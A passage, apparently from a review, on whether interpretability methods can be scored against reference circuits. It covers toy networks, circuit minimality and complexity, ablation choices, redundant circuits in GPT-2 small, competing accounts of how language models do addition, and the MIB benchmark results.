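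*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) found another source for the improvement. The original network stores its inputs along 100 random directions that are not quite perpendicular, and a connection around the neurons carries them directly to the output. If two directions overlap by 0.1, an input of 1 on the first appears as 0.1 on the second. The neurons can reduce the loss by correcting these small errors, which is a different task from computing 100 ReLUs.

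One experiment separated the two jobs by training a network without the random directions and adding the mixing to the target outputs as an adjustable matrix. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the strength of the mixing and disappeared without it. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the part of the space that the mixing matrix emphasises.

On the original network, a decomposition method that returned 100 parts, one for each ReLU, would have seemed correct, while a method that returned something related to the mixing would have seemed to fail, even though it might have been closer to the truth. The assumption about superposition rested largely on the network's low loss, and nobody had worked out the mechanism before using the network as a test.

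Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the test. (Heimersheim is also an author of the original paper and of the critique.) They removed the connection around the neurons, but the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others. They then changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds less to the squared loss than two errors of 0.75 (1 against 1.13), but more to the fourth-power loss (1 against 0.63). With the new loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the obvious solution's.

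This time the researchers worked out the mechanism before offering the network as a reference. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights read each input's function from roughly the neurons in its codeword. To test this, the researchers took the values that one input produces on its codeword and placed them on another input's codeword of the same length. In every case, the network's strongest output was the one for the second input.

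The researchers also replaced the weights with a simplified version that has only three adjustable numbers: one for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and one for the overall scale of the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. With codewords they designed themselves, the ratio was 1.12. They don't fully understand the variation in individual weights that accounts for the remaining difference.

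Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the trained network as ground truth for decomposition methods. The network should work well for judging whether a method finds the codewords, but not for judging claims about the finer variation in the weights. A tester who needed certainty could use a network with designed codewords, which has no unexplained variation.

### Agents graded against human analyses

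Nobody can yet check a circuit in a language model as thoroughly as they can check these small networks, so errors in published accounts of such circuits are harder to detect. Haklay and colleagues found some errors of this kind when they graded their AI agent against six human analyses.

The agent studied one component at a time. It could check where an attention head attended, translate internal values into predictions for the next word, and patch in values from prompts it had written. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, then sorted the components into groups with similar roles.

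GPT-5 graded the agent by matching each of its descriptions to one of the published roles, and the agent scored a point for each correct match. A separate score measured how well the agent's groups agreed with the published groups. The agent's scores were fairly good, but Claude did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked it to answer immediately, without running experiments. Either the experiments added little, or the scores couldn't measure what they added. Some tests were also easy. For example, the published analysis of the greater-than circuit has only two roles, so random matching would be right about half the time.

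Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the published explanations used to score it. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, meaning that it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the model on 150 examples of general text, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label doesn't describe what the head generally does, though it could still be accurate for the sentences in the original study. They also found several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box whose behaviour didn't consistently fit their published role.

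The agent's agreement with an answer key can be as hard to interpret as its disagreement. Claude had memorised the indirect object circuit, but a researcher who read only its reports could easily have missed this, because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, and some of its answers were wrong. For the box-tracking task, there was no direct sign that Claude had memorised the study, but it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one without seeing any data. Few circuits have been studied well, and their components have similar roles, so a plausible guess is often right.

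For these reasons, Haklay and colleagues proposed the measure based on swapping heads' weights, which doesn't require a published answer and gives higher scores to groups of interchangeable heads. They applied it to the published groups and to those proposed by the agent and by the version without experiments.

| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Without experiments, best run |
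|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups scored higher than the agent's average in every circuit, but the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups in three of the five. This is only weak evidence that the human groupings could be improved, because picking the best of fifteen groupings favours the agent. In four of the circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. In the Pythia circuit, which contains the doubtful "previous token" head, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

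The measure can help a researcher choose among several groupings when there is no trustworthy answer key. But the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about each group. An agent that grouped all the name movers together and described them as previous token heads would get the same score as one that described them correctly.

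## Whether a smallest circuit exists apart from the way it is measured

To score a circuit-finding tool, a tester has to turn the description of a mechanism into a list of parts. A listed part that the tool misses is a false negative, and an unlisted part that it returns is a false positive. These counts are fair only if there is a single correct list. If a network has two equally good circuits and the tester lists the parts of the first, a tool that returns the second is penalized for every part the two circuits don't share.

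Researchers usually take the correct list of a circuit's parts to be the minimal one, but people use "minimal" both for circuits from which no part can be removed and for circuits that are as small as possible. Whether a part is necessary also depends on what the tester replaces it with.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to separate four meanings. The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components, and it outputs the exclusive-or (XOR) of all six.

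| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the network outputs x₂. Suppose that a circuit counts as faithful only if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component that it can't lose. The whole network qualifies, because it fails without v₁.
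- It is locally minimal if it can't lose any single component. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ qualifies, although it would still work without both v₂ and v₃.
- It is subset-minimal if it can't lose any group of components either. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ qualifies, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit is smaller. Only v₁ on its own qualifies.

Neither v₂ nor v₄ can be removed from the circuit they form, but v₁ alone is a smaller circuit. The network's five subset-minimal circuits are v₁ and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. If the answer key is v₁, a tool that returns v₂ and v₄ has a true-positive rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 40%, because it misses v₁ and returns two of the five components outside the key.

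A search that removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would stop at five components here when one is enough. It could drop v₆, but removing any other single component changes the output. Hadad and colleagues proved that such a search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network breaks this condition because v₁ alone is faithful and adding v₂ makes it unfaithful. A language model can break it too, since some of its heads lower the score of the right answer.

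Even when the condition holds, there may be more than one smallest circuit. In the network described earlier that outputs 1 if either of two copies of its input is 1, each copy is a smallest circuit.

### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation these searches require. Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one given input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

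Finding the smallest circuit is intractable even in a shallow network. Accepting an approximate answer, such as a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, doesn't make the problem tractable, at least under the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so a tester has no efficient general way to check that a reference circuit is the only one. It is not yet known whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can be found efficiently.

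Quasi-minimal circuits, which have at least one part they can't work without, are easy to find. Suppose a researcher removes the parts of a network in a fixed order until none are left. The full network does the task and the empty one doesn't, so the behaviour must break at some step, and the researcher can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range. With the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. The circuit just before the break needs the part that is removed next, but all its other parts may be unnecessary.

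Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC runs too quickly to be solving the hard problems and is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. In their view, this helps explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts and why its performance varies with the task and settings.

These are worst-case results for plain networks of neurons. Trained networks could be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not. For small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and in some runs the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of that size. The search can therefore find a smallest circuit, but a limit of this kind is needed to confirm that it has.

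### One program with two correct answer keys

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the list of necessary edges depends on the ablation even in compiled networks, whose designers know the program.

Their main example is the compiled network that computes the fraction of x's so far. Its attention head averages marks, 1 for an x and 0 for any other letter, over the positions so far. The head gets the marks from a block of neurons and the positions through a separate edge directly from the input. This edge also carries the letters, which the head does not use.

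Suppose the input is "xacx" and we look at the third position, where the correct output is 1/3, the average of 1, 0 and 0.

- With resampling, we replace what the edge carries with its value on another input, such as "aaxx". The letters change, but the head ignores them. The positions are still 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the output is still 1/3 and the edge seems unnecessary.
- With zero ablation, the head loses the positions and can't separate earlier letters from later ones. If it then attended equally to all four, it would average 1, 0, 0 and 1 and output 1/2. The edge is now essential.

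Conmy and colleagues' answer key listed the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the tools they compared searched with resampled values. The tools therefore lost points for omitting edges that made no difference in their own tests. When Miller and colleagues used the edges that matter under resampling as the key, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all recovered both compiled programs perfectly. ACDC had scored only 0.679 and 0.200 against the old key. Although the programs were known, which edges belonged in the key still depended on the ablation method.

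The new key explains only part of the improvement, because Miller and colleagues also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rate edges directly. The earlier versions rated components and then included every edge between two important ones, even if that edge carried nothing useful. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the old key was at fault.

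Both keys are correct, but for different tasks. Miller and colleagues write, "The ablation partly determines the task." Under zero ablation, the circuit has to work out the positions itself, whereas resampling supplies them. The same applies to a language model's circuit for indirect object identification. Under zero ablation, that circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the replacement values come from similar sentences with other names, it only has to choose between the names.

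### The 87% figure

The 87% faithfulness of the indirect object circuit also depends on how it was measured. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages and treated word positions separately, so a head could belong to the circuit at one word but not another. Miller and colleagues varied these choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
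| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Stop treating word positions separately | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong name. Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, and it gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues found this worrying, because a circuit that scores above 100% is missing something that weakens the full model's preference for the right name.

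The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose that in the full model the gap between the names is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and that in the circuit it is 3 and 2. The average gap is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which also gives the lower figure on their data. Scores for single sentences varied widely, so their circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

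Resampling can also insert a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, accuracy fell to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they used values from an athlete in a different sport, it fell to 0%, because those values favoured the other athlete's sport.

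A circuit that passes with one replacement value may fail with another close to it. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four image classifiers, using either zeros or averages as replacements, then checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full network over a continuous range of replacement values. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits did, depending on the classifier and the method. A search that tested the whole range found circuits of similar size that always passed, but it took minutes or hours instead of a fraction of a second.

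### Redundancy and compensation

Redundant parts make it harder to decide what belongs in the ground-truth circuit. Wang and colleagues noted that when either of two parallel circuits is enough for the task, a description that includes only one of them still counts as faithful.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests a circuit for completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. Suppose the model has two parallel branches, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one branch fails the test, because removing that branch destroys the circuit but not the model. The paper defines minimality to suit this test. A part belongs in the circuit if removing it changes the circuit's behavior after some set of other parts has been removed. Both branches therefore belong, even though the model could lose either one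 and still do the task.

This is why the published circuit includes eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four vary, with some attending equally to both names, for example. Wang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with a simpler one that has no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads of some other types. The gap between the two names' scores is 3.56 in the intact model. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of this, while the published one was off by 0.46.

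The simpler circuit has 13 heads, so a tool that returned it would find exactly half of the published heads while beating the published circuit on faithfulness. The simpler circuit is less complete, because it diverges from the model much sooner when the same heads are removed from both. But the published circuit isn't complete either. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a difference between the circuit and the model, and found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap.

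In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond.

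They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. Later layers made up for part of the loss. An attention layer often contributed more, and blocks of neurons that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. For middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

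Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and later layers restore 7 of them when a search removes that layer. The search measures a loss of 3 points, so with a threshold of 5 it would discard a layer that contributes 10 points in the intact model. It may then keep the later layers that compensated, because the answer now depends on them.

| Kind of part | False negatives | False positives |
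|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Rise if the key lists them, because cutting them from the intact model changes little | Rise if the key omits them and the search has already cut the main heads |
| Parts that work against the answer | Rise if the key lists them and the search rewards strong performance | Rise if the key omits them and the search tries to match the model's full output |
| Parts whose loss later layers repair | Rise if the key lists them, because cutting them seems to do little harm | Rise if the search keeps the parts that do the repairing and the key omits them |

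The published circuit for indirect object identification includes the backup heads. A tool that found only the other 18 heads would have a true-positive rate of 69%, whether it left out the backups by mistake or because the intact model hardly uses them.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A language model has too many edges to test every subset of them, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz tested all of them in small language models.

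The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values with the values they had on a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as changed if the model gave Simba a higher score than Scar.

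| Model | Questions whose answer changed | Neurons in the smallest subset that changed it | Questions with two disjoint subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the answer. Replacing a few of the selected neurons was usually enough to change it, and for 17 of the 28 questions, at least two subsets with no neuron in common each did so. If a reference had listed one of these subsets, a tool that returned the other would have had no true positives.

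That doesn't necessarily mean the model has two mechanisms, because disrupting either step in a single two-step chain can change the answer. These experiments identify places where an intervention is enough to change the answer, whereas a circuit is supposed to be enough to produce it. The results also apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected and to values at the last word of the prompt.

A separate experiment shows why the usual control, a comparison with random neurons, is not enough. Yavuz gave the smaller Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital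 questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied something the model needed to answer at all, but showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. Like the position edge in the compiled network, they mattered under zero ablation but not under resampling.

The neurons in the two-step questions were more specific, with a strong effect on their own question and little on others. But values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than information about Simba.

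### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for whole circuits that do the same task with different edges. They used gradient descent to learn which edges of GPT-2 small to keep, and set the others to zero. The training penalised wrong answers, unnecessary edges, and circuits whose removal left the rest of the model able to do the task. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges.

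For indirect object identification, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name higher every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. If the first circuit were the ground truth, the second would have a true-positive rate of 8%.

The researchers then repeated the search 20 times, with and without the penalty for reusing edges.

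| Search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in at least one circuit | Edges in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 6,560 | 20 |
| With the penalty for reuse | 929 | 99.59% | 7,382 | 11 |

Random starts alone produced very different circuits, so the penalty isn't the main cause. Other tools were also unstable. ACDC checks the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and kept the threshold and the resampling fixed, ACDC's circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

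Chen and colleagues distinguish their alternative circuits from backup heads, which become important only after an ablation. They argue that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the circuits exist, because the intact model may not rely on a circuit that can do the task when everything else is set to zero.

The results also suggest that the two circuits are not independent. When the researchers removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The model still had 93% of the second circuit's edges, so it should have kept performing well if that circuit worked separately. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes with the second one.

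Starting from the 11 edges that all 20 circuits shared, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked. They found a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first block of neurons, then to head 10.7, then to the output. This route is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of any name it attends to.

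A likely explanation is that the head attends equally to every word, since the circuit keeps the input that determines what the head copies but cuts the inputs that determine where it attends. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower John's score more, leaving Mary's higher. If so, the smallest circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that isn't used in the intact model, where the same head lowers Mary's score relative to John's.

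Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable. Cutting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using all three, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names. But in each half the right name is always in the same place, either first or second, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name from there without detecting which one repeats. So success on the two halves isn't good evidence of another way to do the whole task.

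They also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a small amount to the final scores, a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Contributions of 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1, for example, contain three separate sets that add up to 5: the 5 alone, 3 with 2, and 4 with 1. With tens of thousands of edges, such coincidences are unavoidable. The sums don't have to match exactly, because the answer stays the same as long as the right name remains ahead. This explains why so many sets of edges pass the test, but sets that pass by coincidence are poor candidates for separate mechanisms.

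### Whether fixing the conditions is enough

A defender of answer keys could reply that a reference is well defined once the tester has fixed the task, the unit of analysis (such as heads or edges) and the ablation. Miller and colleagues' experiment supports this. Once the key and the tools used the same ablation and the tools all rated edges, every disagreement about the two compiled programs disappeared. The reply also covers the neurons in the capital city questions, which are necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling.

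Specifying the task, the type of component and the ablation method is not enough to determine a single circuit. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits had almost nothing in common, even though all of them were for the same task, made of edges, and tested with zero ablation. The tester must also specify what counts as matching the model. Chen and colleagues mostly required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. With another tool, they compared a loss of this kind with one that required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges under the looser requirement and 34% under the stricter one. A stricter criterion therefore removes many of the alternatives but not all of them.

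The tester could also require the smallest circuit. Once all the conditions are fixed, there must be a smallest size, because a network has only finitely many circuits. But several circuits may have that size, and finding even one may be infeasible. The smallest circuit also may not describe what the model does. The three-edge circuit, for example, is much smaller than the published circuit but is probably a worse account of how GPT-2 small chooses the name.

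Completeness would be a better requirement, because it rules out circuits that stop matching the model once the same parts are removed from both. It would also require a circuit to include both of two parallel branches. But a full test has to try every subset of the circuit's parts, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample.

For a small compiled network, a tester could list every subset-minimal circuit under a stated ablation and accept any of them. Nobody can make such a list for GPT-2 small, so low overlap with a published circuit may mean that the tool failed or that it found an alternative. The tester can partly distinguish these cases by testing both circuits for faithfulness and completeness in the same way, under the same ablation.

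## Whether results on known algorithms carry over to networks nobody has explained

The networks whose algorithms researchers know best are small, trained on a single task and unusually tidy. Large language models are none of these, so a tool might recover the Clock algorithm perfectly and still fail on a model in which thousands of neurons each contribute a little. The small trained networks used as references are also a biased sample, because each became a reference only after someone explained it. How well results carry over is hard to measure, because, as Tan and colleagues note, there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

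The usual reply is that if a tool gives wrong answers on networks where people can check them, they have no reason to trust it on other networks. On this view, passing a test on a known algorithm is necessary for trust but not sufficient. This assumes that a method that fails on a simple, constructed network will also fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues doubted this, because a method may rely on a property that only trained networks have.

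Addition is a good test case. Researchers have explained modular addition in small networks, and several groups have since looked for the algorithm language models use for ordinary sums.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched one attention head or block of neurons at a time. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit averages 0.96 faithfulness over the four basic operations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to keep faithfulness high.

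The researchers then plotted when each important neuron is active. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others depend on only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even. The researchers listed such rules and matched a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. In their account, the model answers 158 because many rules each raise its score slightly, and no neuron calculates 226 − 68.

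Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Zeroing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from those for the rules that apply to a prompt, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. This contradicts the prediction that, if the models add up votes from rules, wrong answers might come from prompts that too few rules cover. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong. The researchers also came up with the list of rules themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on models.

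### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that nine values capture most of the information about a number that the models use in addition. One is the number itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole structure a helix because combining a line with a circle makes a helix.

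In the sum 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324° on the dial that repeats every 10, where each step is 36°. These angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of 5. On the dial that repeats every 100, the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. Since 95 and 195 have the same position on all four dials, only the plain number distinguishes them.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the correct number. At the best layer, the helix raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's actual values and 3.09 when they used a polynomial. They also found a helix for a + b at the last position. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. They concluded that all three models use the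 Clock algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the neurons perform the decisive step, turning the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them. They treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock, but networks that run the Pizza also end up with waves in a + b, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two algorithms.

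The fit is also looser in GPT-J than in the small transformer of *Assign and Add*, where it was almost perfect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, performance was about 75% of what it was with the real inputs. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods that language models use together.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

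Researchers at Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the method they describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a more interpretable component, to approximate the model's blocks of neurons. The transcoder represents the blocks' computation as features, each active on a recognisable kind of input. An attribution graph then maps how the features influence one another on a single prompt.

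For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One approximates the sum by combining features for "near 36" and "near 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, but exactly, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model has to work out the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from their account of the feature. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than the mechanism they had found, so a model's own explanation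 can't replace a reference mechanism.

### Whether there is one algorithm to recover

All three accounts include something that tracks remainders, such as the last digit or whether a number is even, and something that tracks rough size. They differ in how these parts combine. In the Clock, one rotation handles all 100 pairs of last digits, while in a lookup table each pair has its own feature. Under either account, the last digits 6 and 9 give 5, and inserting the value for 9 + 9 should change the last digit to 8.

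The type of explanation found may also depend on the method, since fitting waves to neurons will produce waves and matching them to a list of rules will produce rules. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 2 in the first number would also get the label "first number is even". The two accounts of permutation networks overlapped in the same way until Wu and colleagues found the structure underlying both.

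*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats whether language models add with an algorithm or with heuristics as a long-standing question, and tries to connect the two views with a layer-by-layer account of LLaMA-3-8B. The answer may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch to add learned different solutions depending on how the tokenizer split numbers into pieces. If an answer spans several pieces, the network has to compute each piece as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations of numbers appear. If the answer fits in one piece, several strategies work, and which one the network learns depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights.

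Testers do not yet have a single algorithm to use as the correct answer for addition in language models. Much of the evidence would support a tool's finding of separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but researchers still dispute whether models use the Clock or a lookup table.

### Looking for the carry

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. One of its two parts tests whether a method can find where a language model stores a given variable. For two-digit addition, they chose the carry as the variable.

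Suppose a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and replaces the part of its activations thought to encode the carry with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, which has none. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best interchange intervention accuracy was 65% in Llama 3.1, and results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The same methods can succeed on other variables. Distributed alignment search, the strongest overall, located the representation of the right answer's position in multiple-choice questions with an accuracy of 91% to 100% at the best layer of each model.

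The methods may have missed a carry that the models store in a non-linear form, or the models may not have one. The second explanation fits the three accounts of addition, none of which relies on a carry. A low score here could therefore mean that the reference algorithm is wrong.

### Rankings on two kinds of network

The other part of MIB compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues tested the methods on four ordinary language models, whose correct circuits were unknown, and on a network trained, as in InterpBench, to follow a known circuit for indirect object identification. On that network, they calculated each method's AUC over edges.

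For the ordinary models, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all sizes, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR but worsens CMD as much as a faithfulness of 0.5 does.

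The table shows results for indirect object identification. Edge activation patching measures exactly what edge attribution patching estimates.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution, values from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
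| Edge attribution, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Edge activation patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Requiring tools to pass on a known mechanism first would have ruled it out, which would have been a mistake for GPT-2 small but not for Qwen 2.5, where it also did badly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may be uneven because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

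Ten methods were tested on all three networks. The rank correlation between their order on the known circuit and their order on GPT-2 small is about zero, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation is about 0.65 between the known circuit and Qwen 2.5, and 0.47 between GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5, so results on the known circuit predicted the order on Qwen 2.5 at least as well as results on GPT-2 small did. These figures are rough because ten methods is a small sample, but they suggest that results may carry over poorly between any two networks, whether or not one has a known circuit.

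The two scores also differ in whether they measure how well a method finds the right edges (AUC) or edges that reproduce the behaviour (CMD). When Mueller and colleagues calculated CMD, they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. As they expected, this favoured methods that search with such values. Edge attribution did better with values from other prompts than with averages on every ordinary model and task, but slightly worse on the known circuit. Researchers can also use a known circuit to check whether a method has missed relevant edges, which Mueller and colleagues had no practical way to measure on the ordinary models.

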